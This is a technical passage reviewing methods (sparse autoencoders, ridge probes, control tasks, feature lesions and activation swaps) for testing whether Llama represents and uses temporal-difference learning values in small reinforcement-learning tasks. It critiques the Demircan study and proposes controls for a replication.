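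To measure this, an investigator would randomise Llama's weights, give the network the same prompts that the trained model produced, train new SAEs on its activations and repeat the search. If the best correlation were 0.50, most of the 0.58 in trained Llama would require no training. The original feature could still be useful, because a trained model might make good use of a running average of scores. If the untrained network reached only 0.10, training would have made a large difference.

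This criticism applies less to the study by Demircan and colleagues than to studies that rely on written descriptions of features. They compared features with exact numerical quantities, and in the grid world the Q-value matched the features better than several alternatives did. It is not obvious why random weights would produce that ordering. In the graph task, they also obtained the same ordering from the activations without using SAEs.

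An SAE's features also depend on the random numbers that initialise it, so the feature in block 34 might not reappear in a second SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. An investigator could train five SAEs for the block with different seeds and report the best correlation from each, and the angles between the directions that the best-correlated features add to the residual stream. If the correlations were similar but the directions differed, the block would contain information about TD errors without having a single, stable feature for them. She should report all five results, because picking the best seed would be another round of selection.

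### SAEs and the order of events

Lubana and colleagues identify an assumption about time in the standard SAE training objective. The loss is a sum over activation vectors, each with its own penalty R on its code z. Minimising such a sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under the prior

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the prior is a product, it treats the code at each token as independent of all the others. It also gives every position the same expected number of active features. Yet Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows as a text goes on.

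The SAEs for the Two-Step Task have the same objective. Their training shuffled the vectors, so they received no direct information about the order of episodes. If Llama's activations become richer as it learns the game, a constant penalty could force an SAE to discard more of them late in a run. The SAE might also split one gradually rising quantity into several features for different stages of the run. A feature that is active only in late episodes would then correlate with Q-values, the episode number and anything else that rises during the run.

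The independence assumption is only a preference, so an SAE can still learn a slowly changing feature if it improves reconstruction enough. Earlier work found that ordinary SAE features persist across natural documents. The assumption therefore gives more reason to distrust a failed search than to dismiss a successful one.

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, the Temporal SAE, which splits each activation vector into a predictable part, produced by attention over earlier vectors, and a new part, described by a sparse code. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it explained 73 to 79 per cent of the variance in stories, web text and code, about as much as the best standard SAEs. This split would suit a search for TD learning. Q-values build up over many episodes, so they should appear mainly in the predictable part, whereas the unaveraged TD error responds to unexpected events and should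 appear mainly in the new part. Finding both in the same part would be evidence against TD learning.

### Five controls for a repeat of the study

An investigator repeating the study could run all five of these controls on the existing tasks.

| Control | What it tests | What Demircan and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate features with Q-values from other runs, repeating the search each time | Selection and trends common to all runs | Not reported |
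| Adjust for position in the prompt, last reward and whether the choice is first or second | Drift and simple tracking of scores | No partial correlations; comparisons with myopic and random-reward values |
| Train the SAE and choose the feature on some runs, then measure the correlation on others | Selection and overfitting | Not reported for SAE features; held-out runs only for the classifier in the graph task |
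| Repeat the search with randomised model weights | Matches that require no training | Not reported; repeats with two other trained models |
| Train several SAEs with different seeds | Features peculiar to one SAE | Not reported |

The partial correlations and the comparison with other runs should come first, because they need only the saved activations and the existing SAEs. Held-out runs and new seeds require retraining the SAEs. The randomised model also needs new activations, but it doesn't have to play the game.

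An investigator should also run all the tests on artificial features before applying them to Llama. She could add a known Q-value signal to some activation vectors and a slow, unrelated trend to others, then count how often the tests flag each kind. A negative result from a strict test is informative only if she knows how often the test misses a real signal. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's test, for example, missed 71 per cent of the simulated neurons that encoded value.

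## Decoding value with a probe and asking what computes it

An SAE search succeeds only if one of the learned features happens to match Q-values. A probe doesn't need such a feature, because the investigator trains it directly on Q-values and it can combine all 8,192 coordinates of an activation vector. Demircan and colleagues used a probe only in the graph task and report none for Q-values, although activations like those they recorded would be enough to train one.

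### Fitting the probe

The usual method is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here h is an activation vector, y is the Q-value at that moment, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. If H has one activation vector per row, and the investigator has subtracted the average from each column of H and from y, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

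The probe needs the penalty because the original version of the Two-Step Task yields 6,000 vectors per block, fewer than the number of coordinates in each vector. With λ at 0, the probe could fit almost any 6,000 labels perfectly, even random ones, so it should be judged only on its predictions for new data. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

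The meaning of a good score depends on which data the investigator holds out. She should hold out whole runs, because neighbouring points in a run are so similar that a random split would put near-copies in both the training and the test data. She should also hold out state names, because if the apple always leads to the better rewards, the probe can learn to associate the word "apple" with high values. She should hold out reward placements too. The goal in the Demircan grid is fixed, so a probe that reads only the current cell's coordinates would score well there, but its score would fall if the goal were moved. She should choose λ using only the training runs.

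A probe can predict each action's Q-value with a high R² and still fail to distinguish the better action. Suppose the average of the two Q-values varies between states with a standard deviation of 2, and each action's Q-value is 0.5 above or below that average. A probe that reads only the average has an R² of 0.94 for both actions, but it gives both actions the same value. A separate probe for the difference between the Q-values would reveal this failure.

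### Control tasks

The two-step game illustrates why researchers keep probes simple. Suppose the activations at the start of the game contain the estimates for both actions at the apple, 2 and 8, but no estimate for Left at the start. That missing Q-value is 0.99 × max(2, 8), and

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

so a probe with even a small hidden layer can work it out. Its success would show that the ingredients are present, but the probe would have taken the maximum itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state the general problem: if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

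Their remedy is a control task that only the probe can learn. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
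|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random tags nearly as well as it learns real ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Ranking Llama's blocks by probe accuracy alone could similarly mislead someone about where Q-values appear.

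A direct copy of this control would give each state in the game a fixed random value. It would be useless with new state names, because no probe could know the random value of a state it had never seen. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a control for numerical targets: it shuffles the targets ten times and reports

1 − (probe's error) / (average error on shuffled targets)

But a full shuffle also breaks the link between Q-values and position in the prompt, so a probe that reads only the episode number would still score well.

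*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control for this purpose. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain. The control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe can still use position to predict success. The real probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The equivalent control in the Two-Step Task is to shuffle Q-values between runs at the same episode and choice, which is closely related to session permutation.

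Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the representation cannot contain random labels, but a probe can easily learn labels that depend only on the word from any representation that identifies the word. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the property is absent. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe used.

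### What a probe adds to an SAE feature

If a probe predicts Q-values on new runs and beats its controls, the Q-values can be decoded from the vector as a whole. A matching SAE feature shows more specifically that a single direction tracks them, and SAE training produced that direction without using the Q-values. Neither result shows that the model uses the values.

A linear probe can pick up a Q-value that an SAE discards, if the probe's penalty is not too strong. A probe's failure, given plenty of data, is therefore better evidence than an SAE's failure that the block contains no linearly readable Q-value.

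A probe's weights can differ from the direction along which the model encodes value. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, q + n and n, where q is the Q-value and n is unrelated to it. The perfect probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But a change in the Q-value alters only the first entry, so the model encodes value along (1, 0). An investigator who tried to raise the value by moving the activations along (1, −1) would also change n, and might attribute the effect of n to value.

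### A transformer trained on mazes

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show how the network computed the value. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) combined probes with tests of how a network chooses its actions. They trained three-block transformers without text. Each token described one transition (state, action, next state and reward) from a random exploration of a maze. A last token gave the current state, and they trained the network to output the best action there. Every maze had new random codes for its states, so the network had to learn the layout from the prompt.

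One set of mazes used a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden reward. The other used branching trees with up to 127 states, where the agent could move to the parent or either child. The reward was at the end of a branch. In the grid, the network did almost as well as possible after finding the reward once. Q-learning agents that trained to convergence on the same transitions did worse. In tests designed to allow shortcuts through cells it had never visited, the network took them more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance.

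For the probes, Fang and Rajan used ridge regression on 600 mazes, with a tenth held out. The state codes in the held-out grids were new, but the goals came from the same 21 locations as in training, so the test says little about new reward placements. The target was the state value, which in these mazes is

V(s) = γ^d

where d is the number of moves to the reward. With γ at 0.8, the average error in the grid was as low as 0.04 in the last block. This looks like good evidence of value learning until one compares it with another target, in which d is the straight-line distance. The probes predicted that quantity more accurately.

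The two targets differ because the agent cannot move diagonally. A cell diagonally next to the reward and a cell two steps to the left of the reward are both two moves away, so both have a value of 0.8² = 0.64. By straight-line distance, the diagonal cell is closer and scores 0.73. A network that had learned values from actions should assign both cells the same value. The better fit to straight-line distance suggests that the probe was decoding the grid's spatial layout, but the two targets are so similar on a small grid that the comparison is not conclusive on its own.

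In the trees, the probe could predict value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. With γ at 0.8, its R² was at most 0.53. It did better with γ at 0.4, but a state's value then drops to 0.064 only three moves from the reward, and beyond that it varies too little to guide the choice of moves. A full tree has only four states within two moves of the reward, counting the rewarded state, whereas the network could reach the reward from much farther away.

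Fang and Rajan then tested whether the network plans a path. In one transformer block at a time, they stopped the current-state token from attending to any stored transition involving a chosen state, and measured how much worse the network's choice became. If the network traced a path when choosing, it should need the states along the way, but blocking attention to their transitions made little difference. In the grid, the choice got worse mainly when they blocked attention in the second transformer block to transitions near the current state or the goal.

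They propose that, on the grid, the network arranges the stored transitions into a map, computes the angle from the current cell to the goal, and moves in that direction. By the second block, probes could decode both position and angle from the activations, including those at the tokens for past transitions.

In the trees, the best action is to return to the parent everywhere except at the six states on the path from the root towards the reward. They propose that the network returns to the parent by default, and that earlier tokens come to include a tag marking a transition as part of that path. At the last block, the network could choose correctly while attending only to stored transitions that involved the current state. Restricting attention further, to only those transitions off the path, made its choices worse.

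The stored tokens contain intermediate results as well as the original experience. Fang and Rajan conclude that the method is neither standard value learning nor path planning. The evidence against planning is strongest for the moment when the model chooses. In the trees, the tags seem to spread outwards from the reward through the earlier tokens, which amounts to planning partly in advance. This also resembles how TD learning passes value backwards, except that the tag marks a path instead of storing an amount.

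These mechanisms may not exist in Llama. Training a network to predict the best action in many similar mazes rewards shortcuts that suit those mazes, and networks of the same design learned different methods for grids and trees. Llama had no such training, has 80 blocks instead of three, and has to assemble each transition from several words. The study still suggests two checks on the Demircan results. One is to test whether straight-line distance to the goal predicts Llama's activations better than Q-values do. The other is to record activations at the words for earlier moves, states and points, because recordings at "pick" or "go" could easily miss intermediate results stored there. In the Two-Step Task, a tag for the path to the best reward would also look much like the look-up value.

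### How one block can perform one TD update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer can carry out TD learning exactly. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, they chose a network's weights by hand so that each block performs one TD update. The network estimates state values for a fixed policy and uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into positive weights summing to 1.

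The input has one column for each past transition. The column contains a list of numbers φ for the state the agent left, the list for the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. A final column contains the state whose value the network has to estimate. All values start at 0, so the reward in each column is also that transition's initial TD error. Each block then does the following:

1. Attention compares the final column's state, s, with the starting state of every past transition by computing φⱼ·φ(s). If each state has its own coordinate, this is 1 for the same state and 0 for any other.
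2. It multiplies each transition's TD error δⱼ by this similarity and adds up the products.
3. The block adds the sum to the value estimate, scaled by a step size α and the number of transitions n:

V(s) ← V(s) + (α/n) Σ δⱼ φⱼ·φ(s)

4. The same attention operation updates the entry in every other column, so that it becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s) under the new values.

The next block therefore starts with the correct TD errors and can repeat the procedure. (The network stores the value estimate with a minus sign, which the output reverses.)

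Suppose the prompt for the two-step game includes a single round, in which the player goes from the start to the apple and then earns 8 points. If the step size makes each block add the full errors, the numbers are as follows.

| | Error, start to apple | Error, apple to end | Value of start | Value of apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After block 1 | 7.92 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| After block 2 | 0 | 0 | 7.92 | 8 |

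Two blocks compute the right values from one round, far sooner than the Q-learner in the earlier example, because the network repeats its updates across blocks instead of relying on new experience. If Llama worked this way, its estimates should improve from block to block within a single reading of the prompt, and a learner that updates once per step would be the wrong comparison. Demircan and colleagues found that correlations with Q-values develop gradually over the blocks, but many other computations would produce the same pattern.

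The construction also relies on every transition being able to receive information from all the others, including later ones, but Llama's attention gives each token access only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the error for the first choice rises to 7.92 because its column receives the reward from the column after it. With Llama's restriction and otherwise the same weights, the value of the start would stay at 0, however many blocks there were, until the prompt included a second round. A different circuit might avoid this by collecting the history at later tokens.

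*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces linear attention with standard softmax attention. One attention head adds a weighted average of the TD errors to the current values. Another passes the discounted change in each state's value to the column before it, for computing the next block's errors, so this version also sends information backwards. The proof that the values converge assumes that each state puts more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on transitions from that same state. When γ is 0.99, that is more than 99.5 per cent, so the proof needs attention to separate states almost completely. This condition is sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary.

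### From "can implement" to "does"

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The best evidence on whether it does comes from small networks trained on value estimation. Wang and colleagues trained a three-block network, which reused the same weights in every block, on 4,000 random variants of Boyan's chain, a standard small test problem. They left every weight free to change, and the average result over 30 training runs closely matched the hand-built solution. But the training used TD errors, and the solution did not appear when the transitions or the state features were the same in every task. For a single block, they also proved that training stays within a certain family of weights, which includes TD solutions, once it enters that family, but they did not prove that training reaches it.

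*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the TD weights are among those that minimize a pretraining loss as the number of blocks grows without limit. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax attention, and their trained networks developed the right pattern of weights, although the architecture already included the step that passes values to the previous column. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) extends the approach to networks that perform their updates through the tokens they generate. Llama picks its actions in the Two-Step Task without writing any reasoning first, so it could not use that method there.

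TD may not be the only best solution. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on final values alone cannot identify the TD update, because learners with different step sizes end at the same values. In the paper's experiment, a network trained this way came within 0.04 of TD's final output on new tasks, but its intermediate estimates were off by up to 0.63. A network can therefore produce TD's final values without performing its updates. Llama's training on next-token prediction constrains the intermediate steps even less.

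*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) leaves the same gap. It describes weights that perform gradient descent in a forward pass and finds them in small trained transformers, but only hypothesizes that this extends to language models.

The closest evidence from inside a language model comes from Song and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-32B earlier pieces of creative writing, each labeled with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how much each head in the last 32 layers attended to them. Many heads attended more to responses with high rewards, and others to those with low rewards. This could be the first stage of learning from reward. But heads may attend more to better writing for reasons other than its reward. The task also has no next state, so the result can't show that the model compares a reward plus a later value with an earlier estimate.

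As of October 2026, no published study appears to have traced that comparison through a model trained on text. For Llama in the Two-Step Task, a circuit account would have to identify

- the heads that bring together the state, action and outcome of an earlier step, which the prompt spreads over several words;
- the heads that find earlier visits to a state and retrieve the estimates for its actions;
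- the component that takes the larger of the next state's estimates, discounts it, adds the reward and subtracts the old estimate;
- the route by which the resulting error changes the estimate that Llama uses on its next visit.

If such an account is correct, disabling only the heads that retrieve the next state's estimates should turn Llama into the myopic learner. It should still learn which second choice earns more points, but it should stop learning which first choice leads there.

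## Changing features to see whether the model uses them

Llama might not use a value that can be decoded from its activations. To test this, an investigator changes a feature while the model runs and checks whether the model's choices change. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) also raises this problem for SAE methods in general, arguing that existing methods show which features activate but not which ones change the output when amplified.

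### Editing one feature

Demircan and colleagues made their changes through the SAEs they had already trained. In the Two-Step Task, an intervention has five steps:

1. Llama processes the prompt up to the word "pick", and the investigator takes the activation vector h from block 34.
2. She rescales h as in training, and the SAE's first layer turns it into a code.
3. She changes one entry of the code, for example by setting it to zero, and leaves the others alone.
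4. The SAE's second layer turns the edited code back into a vector, and she reverses the rescaling.
5. She puts this vector in the place of h, and the remaining blocks use it to compute the probabilities of Left and Right.

The second layer is linear, so a feature with activation z adds z times a fixed vector u to the reconstruction. Let ĥ be the reconstruction with no feature changed. Leaving the rescaling aside, setting the feature to zero changes Llama's activation by

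(ĥ − h) − zu

The second term is the intended lesion. The first is the SAE's reconstruction error, which affects Llama even if the investigator changes no features. She therefore needs a control run in which she inserts the unedited reconstruction ĥ. The effect of the lesion is the difference between that run and the lesioned run.

Experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, give mixed results on how much harm a reconstruction does. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms an earlier finding that a reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities significantly more than a random point at the same distance from h. The gap was generally smaller when the random points were statistically more like real activations, and in one layer it nearly disappeared. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives a more favourable result.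 Gradually moving an activation towards a reconstruction had almost the same effect as moving it towards the real activation behind that reconstruction, apart from a small systematic shift.

There are standard ways to measure the damage. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports the relative increase in cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token:

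(CE with reconstruction − CE without) / CE without

*SharedSAE* (2026) also compares the reconstruction with the mean activation vector as a replacement. The reconstruction scores 1 if it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and 0 if it works no better than the mean. For the Two-Step Task, the most useful measure is the change in the probabilities of Left and Right at "pick", because the average change over a whole text could be small even if the reconstruction damaged that prediction.

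The investigator can also avoid the reconstruction error by subtracting zu from the original h. This removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### The lesions in Llama

Demircan and colleagues intervened in all three tasks. For their control lesions, they used the same blocks and zeroed the features whose correlation with the TD error was lowest.

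| | Two-Step Task | Grid world | Graph task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD features changed | One, in block 34 | Four, in four blocks from block 40 onwards | One, in block 64 |
| Behaviour after zeroing | Significantly worse play; choices fit Q-learning less well | Significantly worse predictions of the agent's moves | Next-state accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent |
| Correlations in later blocks | After scaling by −10, substantially lower for Q-values and TD errors | After zeroing or scaling, lower for Q-values and TD errors | After zeroing, lower for the successor representation; TD errors recovered quickly |
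| Control lesion | Choices fit Q-learning no less well | Very small changes in predictions | None reported |

The study doesn't report, for any task, what happens when h is replaced with an unedited reconstruction. A control lesion can partly serve as a substitute, because it also replaces h with a reconstruction. In the grid world, the control lesions used reconstructions in the same four blocks as the TD lesions and hardly affected Llama's predictions, so reconstruction error is unlikely to explain the damage from the TD lesions. The prompts were also the same in every condition, since Llama was predicting another agent's moves. The grid-world result is the study's best evidence that Llama uses something in the TD features.

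In the Two-Step Task, the control lesion addresses only the fit to Q-learning. The learning curves show play with and without the TD lesion, but not with the control lesion, so reconstruction error could account for some of the lost points.

The graph task has no control of either kind. A guess that names a neighbour is right a quarter of the time, and any other guess is always wrong. The fall in Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent therefore means that the share of its guesses naming a neighbour fell from about 97 to about 76 per cent. Reconstruction error in block 64 could have caused part of this drop.

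This result also fits poorly with the feature's proposed role. Demircan and colleagues argue that the TD feature supports learning the successor representation, which describes the graph over many steps, but Llama can name a neighbour from one-step transitions alone. If the lesion had removed only multi-step information, next-state accuracy should have stayed near 25 per cent. The feature, or whatever the reconstruction lost, must have included information about single steps.

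The quick recovery of the correlations with the TD error is harder to interpret, because a network would need the successor representation to compute that error. If these correlations return while those with the successor representation stay low, they may depend partly on something simpler, such as the identity of the current word. Alternatively, later blocks may have restored the error using information from earlier tokens, whose activations still encoded the successor representation to some extent.

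### What the lesions removed

Demircan and colleagues changed only TD features. They did not lesion any feature chosen for matching Q-values, although they had at least one candidate, the feature they plot beside the Q-value of Left. Their evidence that Llama uses Q-values is therefore indirect, since it comes from correlations with Q-values falling in later blocks after they changed the TD features.

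Some of that fall would occur even if no later block used the TD feature. A change in block 34 remains in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it, so if a later SAE's best match for Q-values depends partly on the same direction, its correlation with them will fall too. To show that the TD feature contributes to computing Q-values, an investigator would have to subtract each later block's input from its output and find a drop in what the block *adds* to the stream.

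Scaling by −10 replaces z with −10z, which changes the activation by −11zu, in the same direction as the lesion but 11 times as large. Ordinary SAE activations cannot be negative, so later blocks receive a vector unlike any that Llama normally produces. The SAEs in those blocks were trained only on normal activations and may describe this vector badly. A drop in their correlations could reflect that failure instead of a loss of information, since −10z contains the same information as z. Training new probes on the altered activations would show how much information about Q-values survives.

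In the preprint, Demircan and colleagues describe this intervention as clamping the feature by a value of −10. Clamping usually means holding a feature at one fixed value, which, unlike scaling, removes its information. A replication would ideally test both.

Zero isn't a neutral value for a TD feature either. Suppose the feature's activation is 2 + 0.5δ, where δ is the TD error. An outcome that matches expectations then gives an activation of 2, and an activation of 0 corresponds to an error of −4. If Llama uses the feature as an error signal, setting it to zero has the same effect as making every outcome 4 points worse than expected, rather than switching learning off. Holding the feature at its value for zero error, here 2, would be a cleaner lesion.

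The effect of a lesion should also depend on its timing. In Q-learning, the TD error changes the stored estimate for the last action, but the choice rule uses only the stored estimates. Removing the error should therefore impair later choices but not the current one, unless the network is still updating its estimates at the lesioned word. Demircan and colleagues replaced the activation before each choice, but they do not specify whether the lesion also applied to earlier occurrences of "pick" in the same prompt. An investigator could lesion only the earlier occurrences in one condition and only the latest one in another. Damage mainly from the earlier lesions would support interpreting the feature as a learning signal, whereas damage mainly from the latest one would suggest that it contains something Llama needs for the choice itself, such as the current state or the action probabilities.

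The poorer fit to Q-learning does not show what the lesion removed, because any damage that makes Llama choose more randomly will make its choices harder to predict with Q-learning and with most other learners. Scores for each choice would be more informative. If the lesion only stopped later value from being passed back to the first choice, Llama's average should fall towards 6.5 points per episode, the score of a player who guesses the first choice and then makes the best second choice. The myopic learner should also predict Llama's choices about as well as Q-learning does.

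The grid world offers a similar check. Deleting the rewards from the prompt lowered the probability of the agent's actual move by at most about 0.07, so a lesion that removed only what Llama had learned from rewards should lower it by no more than that. If the TD lesion lowered it by 0.2, most of the drop would have to come from losing information that Llama could get without rewards, such as the agent's past moves from each cell.

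### Matching the control features

The control lesions are a fair comparison only if the control features were about as active as the TD features, and Demircan and colleagues do not report the activity of either. A feature that is nearly always zero will have a low correlation with almost anything, and zeroing it will change almost nothing. Lesioning such a feature is a useful test of the reconstruction, but it is weak evidence about whether the TD feature is special. "Lowest correlation" is also ambiguous, since it could mean closest to zero or most negative. A feature with a strong negative correlation would also contain information about the TD error.

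A fair control should at least change the activation vector by the same distance, which for feature i is zᵢ times the length of uᵢ. But distance predicts the effect of a change poorly. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the effect of changing a feed-forward layer's output can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. An estimate from the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's loss changes as the activation moves in each direction, predicted the effect better than distance did, especially for small changes and in later layers.

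The investigator can use gradients to choose controls that disturb Llama's predictions of ordinary text as much as the TD feature does. She should not match the controls on their effect on Left and Right, because that is the effect she wants to test.

Because a block has only a few dozen active features, she can also lesion each one in turn. If the TD feature did the most damage out of 30, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 30, or about 3 per cent. If ten other features did as much damage, the result would be weak evidence that the model uses TD errors. Cho and colleagues' related method trains a policy to select which SAE features to amplify at each token and records its selections.

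### When a lesion breaks the whole task

Pan and colleagues also zeroed SAE features in their alchemy study, and their results illustrate how little we can learn from a drop in performance. In Llama 3.1 70B, they zeroed the features that best matched uncertainty (r = 0.73) and empowerment (r = 0.55).

Zeroing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid because it tried to combine elements it did not have. Too few valid moves remained to analyze its strategy. Zeroing the feature evidently damaged something more basic than the model's use of uncertainty, perhaps its record of which elements the prompt contains. A player who stopped caring about uncertainty would make different choices but could still name the elements in its inventory. This damage could not be predicted from the feature's high correlation with uncertainty. Pan and colleagues instead conclude that uncertainty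 has a fundamental role in how the model understands the task and its history.

Zeroing the empowerment feature had a narrower effect. Pan and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly empowerment and uncertainty influenced the model's choices, and the weight of empowerment fell after they zeroed the feature. A regression weight is a better measure than a total score because it shows whether the model relied less on that specific quantity. But the weight was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall.

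In the 8-billion-parameter version, by contrast, zeroing the uncertainty feature greatly reduced the weight of uncertainty, and performance fell markedly. This is closer to what one would expect from removing uncertainty alone. Zeroing the empowerment feature had little effect on either the weights or performance. Pan and colleagues report no lesions of unrelated features in either model, so it isn't clear how much damage an arbitrary lesion in the same layers would do.

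They also multiplied the features by other factors, which for uncertainty were 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0. A factor of 1.0 leaves the feature unchanged, so it serves as the control that the Demircan study lacks. For empowerment, performance came closest to its original level at a factor of 1.5 and was lower at the other factors. If those included 1.0, the reconstruction alone made the model play worse, and part of the drop in performance at a factor of 0 is unrelated to empowerment.

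### Predicting the size of the change

A more demanding test raises a feature by a chosen amount and predicts how far the choices will move. For a softmax learner with two actions, the log-odds of choosing Left are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (Q(s, Left) − Q(s, Right)) / τ

where τ is the learner's temperature, or 1/β in the earlier formula. Adding an amount to the Q-value of Left should raise the log-odds by that amount divided by τ. If τ is 2 and Llama chooses Left half the time, adding 3 should raise the log-odds from 0 to 1.5 and the probability of Left to about 82 per cent. The same rule gives predictions for other amounts and starting points.

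| Added to the Q-value of Left | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 18% | 67% |
| +1 | 29% | 62% | 94% |
| +3 | 53% | 82% | 98% |
| +6 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The investigator should estimate τ from Llama's normal choices before she changes the feature, and keep that value afterwards. To work out how much to add to the feature, she can regress its activation on the Q-value in runs that she did not use to find the feature. If the slope is b, adding 3 to the Q-value means adding 3b to the activation.

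This works well only when the feature closely matches the Q-value. Regressing the Q-value on the activation would give a required change of 3b/r² instead of 3b, where r is their correlation. The two answers differ by a factor of 1.2 at r = 0.9, and by a factor of 3 at r = 0.58, the correlation of the TD feature in block 34. The smaller answer is right if the rest of the feature's variation is unrelated to the Q-value, but the investigator may be unable to tell whether it is. With a weak match, almost any shift in the right direction could then look like a success.

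She can make further predictions from the same formula. Raising the feature for Right should lower the probability of Left by the corresponding amount. Raising both actions' features by 3 should leave the choice unchanged, because only the difference between the Q-values matters. A feature that encoded the state value, or that made Llama more decisive, would not produce this pattern.

However, a feature for the probability of choosing Left could pass the main test exactly. If Llama's log-odds follow the softmax formula, this feature rises with the Q-value of Left, and the regression will assign it a slope that gives the correct shift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein identified the same confusion between action values and choice probabilities in studies of the striatum. To rule out such a feature, the investigator has to change a value at one choice and look for the effect at a different choice.

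Suppose Right is already the best action at the apple, and she adds 3 to its value there during one episode. At the start of the next episode, Llama's probability of picking Left should depend on how it uses the changed value:

- A learner that looks ahead values Left at 0.99 times the best value at the apple. Its estimate for Left rises by 2.97, and a probability of 50 per cent becomes about 82 per cent.
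- A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 corrects its estimate by a tenth of the change in the TD error, or 0.297. Its probability rises from 50 to about 54 per cent.
- If the feature marks only the probability of picking Right at the apple, the first choice should not change at all.

A network that repeats its TD updates from block to block could produce a shift between 54 and 82 per cent, so a result in between would be hard to interpret. Finding no change would also be ambiguous, because Llama might have recalculated the value from the points in the prompt. Even so, this test uses an intervention to check the claim that Llama's values are TD-learned, which measuring a drop in overall performance cannot do.

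A similar test could use the TD features to add 10 to the TD error after a Left choice. At a learning rate of 0.1, this should raise the estimate for Left by 1. If τ is 2, Llama's probability of choosing Left should rise from 50 to 62 per cent the next time it faces that choice. Subtracting 10 instead should lower it to 38 per cent. Nobody appears to have published either test for Llama in a small MDP. The value neurons in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* would be a more direct target than TD features, but they come from models that reason in text.

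### Swapping activations between prompts

Adding a fixed amount to a feature may still create activations that Llama never produces. An investigator can avoid this by taking the new value from another run of the model.

She writes two prompts that differ only in one reward. In prompt A, picking Right at the apple in an earlier episode earned 8 points, and in prompt B it earned 2. Both end at the apple, just before the next choice. She runs Llama on A and saves its activation at the final "pick". She then runs it on B, puts the saved activation in the same position, and lets the model continue. If the log-odds of Right move towards their level in A, information about the reward passes through that block at that word. The share of the effect that passes through it is

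(log-odds after the swap − log-odds in B) / (log-odds in A − log-odds in B)

If the log-odds are 1.5 in A, 0 in B and 1.2 after the swap, the share is 80 per cent.

Swapping the whole vector transfers everything that differs between the two runs, including the action probabilities. To test a single feature, the investigator encodes both activations and adds only (z_A − z_B)u to the activation from B. This introduces no reconstruction error, and both values of the feature come from normal runs. If the single feature transfers nearly as much of the effect as the whole vector, it probably accounts for most of the reward's influence on the choice at that point.

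The Q-learner also predicts how much the model's choices should differ between the prompts. With a learning rate of 0.1, changing one reward from 8 to 2 in the latest visit lowers the estimate for Right at the apple by 0.6. With τ at 2, this changes the log-odds by 0.3, enough to move a probability from 50 to 57 per cent. A change this small would be hard to detect from sampled choices, but Llama's probabilities show it directly.

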